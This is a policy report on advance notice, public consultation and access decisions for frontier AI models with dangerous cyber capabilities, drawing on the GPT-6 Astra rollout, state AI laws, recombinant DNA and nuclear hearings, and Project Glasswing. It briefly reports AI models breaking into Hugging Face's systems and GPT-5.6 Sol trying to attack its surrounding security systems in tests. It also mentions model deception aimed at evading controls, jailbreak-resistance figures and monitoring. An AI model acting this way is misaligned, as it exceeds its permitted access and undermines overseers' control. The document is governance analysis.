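Under the state laws, every three months large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from models that their own staff use. This is the closest the laws come to advance notice, because a state official could learn from it about a model that the company has not announced. But releases now come quickly, and the whole Astra episode, from first warning to rollout, could have fallen between two summaries. California also lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change.

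The public can't read these summaries, because all three states exempt them, like incident reports, from their public-records laws. The California legislature justified its exemption by saying that releasing the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The first are due in January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

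The incident deadlines apply to few events. Most of the defined incidents involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. No one died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so California's duty to report would probably have depended on that exception. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

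OpenAI wants a wider duty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that companies should have to notify affected organisations promptly and in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets past their security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This duty would apply even if nobody was hurt.

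From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials can contact. It need not mention any model or capability. The contact details are useful in an emergency, but the statement won't warn officials that one is likely.

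The EU Code comes closer to advance notice. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, and must keep the report up to date, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The public gets little of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies should publish high-level summaries when these are needed to reduce risks, but needn't do so for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Outsiders such as hospitals would therefore learn nothing from the main report unless the company or the AI Office chose to share some of it.

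The EU rules also carry heavier penalties. The AI Office can begin enforcing the Act's rules for new models in 2026 and for existing ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The New York and Illinois maximums rise to $3 million for repeat violations, though the Illinois figure comes from the engrossed bill, which the Illinois General Assembly published before enactment. The state fines apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and report incidents.

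### Turning these duties into advance notice

Developers will probably treat the state laws as one system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the companies operate in all of them. OpenAI (2026) has written a single governance document that covers both California's law and the EU Code. The drawback is that any gap the three state laws share becomes a national one. The most obvious is that none of them sets a minimum number of days between the safety report and the release.

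Legislators could require advance notice by replacing "before, or concurrently with" with a fixed period before release. New York may not need a new law, since the RAISE Act allows the responsible office to consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. A rule requiring notice before release seems to qualify, although a developer might argue in court that the legislature had already chosen the timing.

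A company could also commit itself to giving notice by promising it in its published safety framework. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and the Illinois bill had the same rule. A promise of 30 days' public notice of any model with a given capability would therefore be enforceable. But a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the promise and release the model before anyone outside had read about the change. To prevent this, the framework would also need to promise public notice before the developer withdraws the commitment.

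Anthropic has gone some way towards regular, forward-looking disclosure. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safety measures it plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Readers of a Roadmap can later check whether the promised safeguards exist, which they cannot do with a report published on release day. But Anthropic writes both documents itself, and neither is a substitute for a dated warning about a particular model that invites responses.

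### GPT-6 Astra, 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI published its first warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. The company said it had run the decisive tests over the past few days and had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It compared the warning to one it gave about biology in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in that field.

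In an update on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Outsiders could hardly have learned any of this if the company had not disclosed it.

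OpenAI published the confirmation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, and the first users received the model on 3 September. The two main notices unevenly covered the items that a useful notice should include.

| | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity, with the definition | Critical, with examples of what the model had done |
| Evidence | Preliminary tests and expert assessments, without scores | Test scores and descriptions of working attacks |
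| Safeguards | Isolated testing, restricted network access, monitoring, a pause on work that did not meet the new controls | Better refusal of harmful requests, closer watch on high-risk accounts, monitors that stop unauthorised actions |
| Access | No details | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, then for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| Still undecided | Whether Astra was Critical; release date | Exact release date, given only as "soon"; fuller results, due at launch |
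| How to respond | No invitation | No invitation |

The September evidence was fairly detailed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led exercise, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

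OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, the company also relies on separate filters and monitoring. Another test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a new round of attempts to break the safeguards was still under way two days before the rollout.

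Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) led with the access limits, which were probably the most important news for other companies. A bank's security team learned that it would not get the advanced features at first, though selected testers would. It did not learn how OpenAI had chosen those testers or how to apply to join them, and it had two days to act on the news.

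Neither notice names anyone outside OpenAI who could have delayed or changed the release. In August the company promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model, but testing it would not in itself give them a say in what followed. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It also decided on 28 August to restart the large training run, which the public learned about four days later. Officials may have had more influence than the notices record. If they asked for limits on Astra, as they had for GPT-5.6 in June, the public had no way to see the request or take part in the discussion.

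The 27 days still had some value. Software makers and security teams could speed up their repairs, journalists and legislators could ask questions while the answers might still matter, and OpenAI strengthened its controls. But the period was badly arranged for public comment, because the information commenters most needed came at the end.

A fixed notice period could have corrected this, but its effect would have depended on when it began. A 30-day period starting with the August warning would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual rollout. Starting with the September confirmation, it would have ended on 1 October, delaying the rollout by four weeks. The earlier start is easier to defend because it delays the developer much less, but people would be commenting on a notice with no scores or access plan. A reasonable compromise is to start the period at the first warning and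 require a draft access plan within the first week or so, leaving the rest for responses. The developer would have to extend the period if it later changed the plan substantially.

### Objections to early notice

Early notice may alert attackers that a powerful tool exists, giving them a reason to steal it or look for ways around its safeguards before defenders are ready. The worry is strongest when a notice includes details. OpenAI's September post disclosed that Astra had found two unknown flaws during tests on V8 and that the company was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. An attacker could infer that V8 or the software around it was worth searching. The clue was weak, since everyone assumes that browsers have undiscovered flaws, but the notice would have been just as useful to the public if OpenAI had left out this detail or added it after the flaws were fixed.

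A general statement of capability gives away much less. Capable attackers already follow the progress of AI models and can guess what the next one will do. Many hospitals and small utilities cannot, so a public statement should help them more than it helps attackers, if it includes something they can do, such as installing updates faster. Even the existence of a capability may sometimes need to stay confidential for a while. The developer can then notify a public body first and publish when the danger has passed, with a deadline set in advance so that the delay can't continue indefinitely.

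Rivals also learn from the same notice that the capability is possible and roughly when to expect the product. This may encourage them to hurry, which would harm safety. However, the developer need not explain how it trained the model, and the state laws already allow companies to redact trade secrets. With four weeks' notice, rivals gain four weeks at most, because they will see the model at release anyway. The earlier the notice, the greater the risk. Competitors would learn a good deal about a company's plans from nine months' warning, so very early notices should probably go to a public body in confidence, or describe the expected ability without a product name or date.

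Companies that give notice while others stay silent bear this disadvantage alone. Requiring all of them to give notice would remove most of it, since each would learn about the others. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules, and Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" at present. He wants mandatory rules to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems, so smaller developers would not have to give notice, even of a specialised model with dangerous abilities.

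A warning that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising for it. Customers may read "Critical in cybersecurity" as "the best at cybersecurity". OpenAI's September post has some features of a product launch. It compares Astra favourably with the previous model several times, mentions its efficiency and calls it the company's "most aligned model to date". But the company also described delays, remaining risks and legitimate work that the safeguards might interrupt, which an advertisement would be more likely to omit. A notice can be both sincere and promotional, and readers cannot separate the two motives by reading the text.

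Readers can check a company's claims about a coming capability if the advance notice follows a standard form. A form that requires unfavourable results and the names of outside testers gives the company less freedom to choose what to report than a blog post does. Readers can then compare the notice with the fuller report at release and ask about any result that has changed or disappeared. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those in a notice that the company gives voluntarily. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would apply more easily to an invented danger than to a real one that was somewhat exaggerated.

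## Consulting the public

OpenAI's notices about GPT-6 Astra did not ask for replies. Governments and companies that want the public's views mainly use notice and comment, public hearings, citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and large online consultations. Regulators of biology and nuclear power have decades of experience with public hearings and with notice and comment. AI developers have mostly used deliberative polls and online consultations, on easier questions than whether to release a dangerous model.

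### Five methods

American federal agencies make most of their rules by *notice and comment*. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, and anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. When it publishes the final rule, the agency must answer the significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. Nobody selects the participants, and they learn only what the notice contains or what they find out for themselves. Most detailed comments therefore come from companies and advocacy groups that can pay someone to write them. The process mainly requires staff time from the agency, but it often takes more than a year from proposal to final rule.

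A request for information is a weaker version. The agency asks questions without proposing a rule, and it need not answer the replies. By February 2026 CAISI had issued one on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and announced listening sessions for particular industries, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). CAISI writes voluntary standards, so the replies could improve its guidance but not lead directly to a binding rule.

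At a *public hearing*, legislators or officials question witnesses they have chosen, creating a public record. A hearing costs little and takes about a day, plus preparation. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the first three companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and that SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded from the answers that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. A company would be unlikely to volunteer that information in a press release. But a city council has little power over how these companies train their models, and the audience had no part in any decision.

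A hearing loses most of its value when it is held in private. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators and technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of them. They also blame the secrecy for the later failure of several AI bills. That claim is harder to establish, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and bills often fail after public hearings too.

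The organisers of a *citizens' assembly* invite people at random, then draw lots among the volunteers to form a group that resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. Members hear experts and interested parties, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 residents took part and wrote 20 proposals, mostly about privacy, transparency and human control. The European Commission ran a larger panel on democratic resilience in 2026, with AI among its topics. About 150 people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

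Assemblies are fairly expensive because the organisers must recruit, pay and look after the members. France's climate convention of 2019–20 brought 150 people together for seven sessions over about nine months and cost more than €5 million. Meeting online is cheaper. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial with two English councils. In Camden, one of the two, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them then discussed it in three online sessions.

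A *deliberative poll* measures how people's opinions change when they learn about a subject. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, then ask the same questions again. A control group that does not deliberate can show whether opinions would have changed anyway. The result is a set of percentages, so participants need not agree on a text, but they usually cannot propose an option that the questionnaire leaves out. The discussions may take only a weekend, though preparing the materials and recruiting the sample takes months. Dropouts can spoil the sample. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a poll in which 1,068 people answered the baseline survey. Of the 570 in the treatment and control groups, 271 completed the survey after deliberation.

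A *large online consultation* is open to thousands or millions of people, who may write comments, vote on one another's statements or answer an AI interviewer. Participants usually select themselves and learn little about the issue. Collecting the answers can take as little as a week, but someone must then analyse them. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe (2021–22) combined wide participation with in-depth discussion in smaller groups. Fortune (2023) reports 5 million website visitors and 700,000 event participants, alongside four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens.

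Organisers increasingly use AI to summarise the responses. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that these summaries tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put them in a vague category or omit them. This matters for sensitive capabilities because the few people who run a water system may see a danger that thousands of other respondents have missed. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them object.

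### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

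About 140 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, nearly all of them scientists, with a few lawyers and a small group of journalists. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment, such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to postpone some experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous germs. On the last evening the lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if someone got hurt, which helped persuade doubters to accept rules.

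Asilomar is a good precedent for scientists acting before a disaster, but it was a poor public consultation. The organisers chose the participants and left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. People who lived near the laboratories had no part in the conference.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a chance to have a say the following year, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second highest of the four physical containment levels in the new federal guidelines. After two crowded hearings in June and July 1976, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 and P4 work for three months, and later extended the pause. The city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what to do next.

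The board had eight voting members, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. The chair was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The others were a structural engineer, a physician, a nurse, a nun, a former city councillor, a community activist and a university teacher trained in the philosophy of science. The board met about twice a week for four months and spent more than 100 hours on the work. Members visited laboratories, heard scientists on both sides, and staged a mock trial in which the two sides could question each other.

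In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, use bacteria weakened further than the guidelines required for some experiments, and check whether organisms were escaping or surviving in workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee would include a community representative, and a city committee would oversee them all. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the first American law on recombinant DNA, an ordinance that followed the recommendations closely and banned P4 work in the city.

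The board's work had an effect because the research at issue had stopped, so both the universities and their critics needed a result, and because an elected council was ready to turn the advice into law. The board was not a statistically representative sample of Cambridge residents, since one official had picked its members. The decision did the local industry no visible lasting harm. Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge in large numbers, though the ordinance may have had little to do with that.

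At the federal level, NIH had set up the committee that Berg asked for, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), in October 1974. It first met immediately after Asilomar. Its members were initially scientists, but in 1978 the health secretary enlarged it to 25 members and gave more seats to people from fields such as law, ethics and public health. It met in public, and NIH published major proposals for comment before the committee considered them. The committee could only advise the director of NIH, whose rules bound only institutions that took the agency's money. When companies began to submit their plans voluntarily, the committee discussed them in closed session to protect trade secrets. The RAC could therefore review confidential information within a largely public process, but it gave the companies' neighbours less of a say than Cambridge had given its residents.

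### Nuclear licensing hearings

Cambridge called its hearings because a mayor and council chose to. American nuclear law gives people a right to one. Anyone whose interest a reactor licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing, and living within about 50 miles of a power reactor has usually been enough to qualify. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and streamline the hearings. The procedure he told it to revise worked like this:

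1. The NRC publishes a notice of the application, and people have 60 days to petition.
2. The petitioner must submit at least one *contention*, a specific objection with supporting facts or expert opinion that shows a real dispute about something the NRC has to decide. "Nuclear power is dangerous" would fail, but "the flood study omits the upstream dam" might succeed.
3. A board of three judges, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, admits or rejects each contention.
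4. The parties file evidence on the admitted contentions. The judges hold a hearing, where they ask most of the questions themselves, and then issue a written decision.
5. A losing party can appeal to the commissioners and afterwards to a federal court.

Some evidence, such as details of a plant's guards and barriers, would help a saboteur. A petitioner who needs protected information can ask for it within days of the notice, and must show a likely right to take part and a need for the information. If the NRC agrees, the petitioner signs a non-disclosure agreement under a protective order. Access to security plans also requires a background check. The petitioner then gets extra time to write contentions about the material, and the judges can close part of the hearing. This lets the petitioner challenge a secret document without making it public, though neighbours without access must trust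 the petitioner to do it well.

Critics say the hearings rarely change the outcome. By the time a hearing starts, the applicant and the NRC's staff may have spent years agreeing on the design. The rules on contentions exclude broad questions, and objectors must pay their own lawyers and experts, because Congress forbids the NRC to fund them. Boards very rarely refuse a licence. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of construction. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant had its licence by early 1985.

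The number of refusals somewhat understates the influence of the hearings. Applicants who expect a challenge have a reason to fix weak points first. Taking part also helps objectors challenge decisions in court. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that forced the NRC's predecessor to take environmental effects seriously in all its licensing. But a right to a hearing is worth much less if the hearing starts after everyone with power has decided.

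An AI version could copy the automatic start and the protective orders. It would need a wider test of who may object, since a person harmed by a cyberattack may live anywhere. It would also need public funding for objectors, because otherwise other AI companies might be the only parties able to write an acceptable contention about a frontier model.

### What AI developers have tried

AI companies began experimenting with public input in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They cast some 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. According to the Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), this model was less biased than a control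 model on all nine dimensions tested and equally competent on a range of tasks.

It is less clear how much of this reached the public. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote that Anthropic's next released model "was based on the constitution we created", but Ovadya and colleagues write that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a deployed model. The narrower claim is more credible because it distinguishes the research model from the product, and because the Project had an interest in reporting a large result. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. A small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and the model itself, but without a public process, as Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

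OpenAI also started in 2023, with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build and test ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In a separate exercise that October, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI ranked the risks from language models that most concerned the American public.

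OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that the company ran that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects such as politics and sexual content. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and set others aside.

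The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. Participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI had chosen the prompts and answers. The model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preferences, which may have moved its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI admits most of this, and adds that it did not show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood them. It did publish the data, so outsiders can examine how it interpreted participants' responses. Participants also judged the examples alone, without discussion, so the exercise was closer to a detailed survey than to deliberation.

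Meta has used deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums. One in 2022, on harassment in virtual reality, involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. A later one on generative AI had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in an Industry-Wide Forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Outside academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing papers for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent needed their approval before completing an action. The lab announced another forum, with more companies, for 2026.

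In its largest public consultation, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews took place within one week in 2025. They covered only people who already used Claude, and didn't ask them to decide anything.

The table lists each exercise's grade on the Democracy Levels scale, where level 1 means that the public only advises. Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. The other grades are based on their definitions.

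| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | 10 teams and the people they recruited | Methods of collecting views | 0, since no decision depended on them |
| OpenAI's risk ranking, 2023 | Members of the US public | Which risks worry people most | 1 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI | 1,545 people in four countries | Chatbot behaviour | 1 |
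| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Model behaviour on disputed topics | 1 |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in two countries | Uses and limits of AI agents | 1 |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users | Uses of AI and hopes for it | 0 or 1 |

None of the results in this table were binding on a developer, and none of the exercises covered whether, when or to whom a company should release a sensitive capability. Of the exercises that companies ran, the risk ranking came closest. The closest outside case is probably a citizen jury in Brussels, which considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* reports that the jury's organisers used fiction and AI-generated pictures to help residents think about a technology that did not exist yet. That technique could be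 useful for capabilities that are still a year away. But the jury discussed an ethical problem in a public service, and its scenario did not include an attacker trying to misuse the system.

Higher levels are possible inside a company. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, and gives non-binding advice on broader policy, which they place at level 1. They note that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The scale measures only how much power a company has given away, so a plan that cites it should also state how participants were chosen and how much they learned. Ovadya and colleagues list these qualities separately, along with others such as whether the process can withstand manipulation.

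They also argue that the case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision harms third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Their example is the safety thresholds that a developer must meet before it releases an increasingly capable model. Hospital patients can't opt out if someone uses such a model to attack the hospital's computers. So far, companies have consulted the public about the tone and manners of their models, where users can often change the settings or switch to a rival.

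### What opinion polls can add

Polls are the cheapest evidence of what people want. In one that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly 8 in 10 consider government regulation urgent but that there is little agreement on who should carry it out. In one survey he mentions, respondents trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry.

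These figures count against Himmelreich's claim that there is no real demand for legitimation. But the question about a pause, as Austin describes it, asked about AI development and data centres together, so someone might have said yes only because they object to a data centre's use of water. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, calls polls "only broad indicators" of how people may judge particular proposals.

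Someone who supports limits on hacking tools may change their view, or hold it more firmly, after learning that the limits would stop a small clinic from testing its own network. The Industry-Wide Forum shows how a condition such as user approval can change people's answers. A planner could use polls to choose questions for a citizens' panel and later to test whether the wider public accepts the panel's recommendations.

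### Four objections

Lay people would be bad at estimating how likely a model is to find a flaw in a particular browser, and nobody should ask them to. The Cambridge board took its facts from scientists and decided which precautions the city should require. Its members did not entirely reject either side's position, and they allowed the research, which shows that lay people do not always vote for a ban out of fear. One successful board does not prove that others would do as well, and this one had more than 100 hours, whereas an online forum may give its participants only a few. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) sensibly proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, while officials handle the emergency itself.

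*The organisers control the agenda.* This is the most damaging objection to the companies' experiments. Claudia Chwalisz, in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, observes that laboratories set the agenda and often keep the key questions off it. She also criticises narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know nothing about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* supports her point about the agenda. The guiding questions it lists were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not yet release such agents had little opportunity to say so.

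An independent organiser would help. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly on AI in Britain, and Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended an assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a global assembly independent of both laboratories and governments. They argue that rivals need a witness they can all trust before any of them will slow down, and that evaluators engaged by the laboratories can't fill that role.

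An independent assembly has no power over the developer. A month earlier Landemore had proposed starting instead with a worldwide consultation run through the AI companies' own products, since nobody else could reach so many people so quickly. Slower assemblies with public backing would correct the results later. But the companies would control the first draft, and much of a first draft tends to remain after revision. Another proposal, described by Democracy Without Borders, would put a citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board or replace the appointed members with one. This would give the assembly power over the company, but it would also require ordinary people to run it.

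A panel can decide a good deal even though the decisive facts are sometimes secret. It doesn't need to see a working attack to judge how long a hospital should have to install repairs before a hacking tool goes on general sale. Where protected facts would change the answer, a few members or their chosen expert could read them under a protective order, an approach suggested by the nuclear hearings. In other cases, nobody may have the facts. The companies at the New York hearing couldn't put a number on catastrophic risk, and a panel should hear that from them directly.

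Governments often ignore the results of public deliberation. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work. The Irish assembly that considered the constitutional ban on abortion had more success. Its recommendations went to a parliamentary committee and then to a referendum in 2018, in which voters repealed the ban by about two to one. Both assemblies were advisory, but the Irish members could see in advance which institution would take up their work and how it could become law.

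A developer that won't accept a binding result can still move from level 1 to level 2 by promising to adopt the recommendations unless it formally vetoes them by a deadline and gives written reasons. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fell short of this because its reviewers had no fixed criteria for rejecting a change. In most cases the promise would place little burden on the developer, and outsiders could soon tell whether it had wanted advice or only publicity.

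### What a panel could have decided about Astra

A consultation on Astra could have started in December 2025, when OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach the High cyber level. An independent organiser could have asked a randomly selected panel a narrow question: what must happen before ordinary customers can use a model that can find and exploit serious flaws on its own? Hospitals, software makers, security researchers and OpenAI would have given evidence. The panel would not have needed to know the model's name or release date.

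The panel could have settled which defenders should get access first, how much legitimate security work the safeguards may block, and what evidence would justify wider access. If it had taken four months, as in Cambridge, it would have finished by the spring of 2026, well before the August warning. OpenAI would then have known what the panel expected before writing an access plan, and could have stated in its September notice which recommendations it followed and which it did not.

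## Deciding who gets a restricted capability

A developer that restricts a model has to choose who may use it. In 2026 Anthropic invited selected organisations, OpenAI checked the identity of people who applied, and the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. American biologists work under a much older system, in which Congress and federal agencies set the conditions for holding dangerous germs.

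### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

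In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that it did not plan to release this model generally and would instead give it to 11 named partners for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

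The announcement described the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted, but not how it had chosen among such organisations. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but a hospital or a water company had no similar way to apply.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) came closer to stating a criterion. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also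 had to meet security requirements, which the post did not list.

The 100-million figure is a sensible way to rank software suppliers, because one repair protects all their customers, but it works poorly for the customers themselves. A regional hospital will never affect 100 million people, yet it may run old equipment that no supplier maintains any more. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than any company can pick by hand.

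In August Anthropic began to offer limited access to Claude Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can instruct the model directly. Claude Security customers can't ask the model to write an attack, but they can have it scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which most hospitals need more than the model itself.

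### How many flaws Glasswing found, and how many anyone fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of that total because publishing the details would expose unrepaired software.

Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

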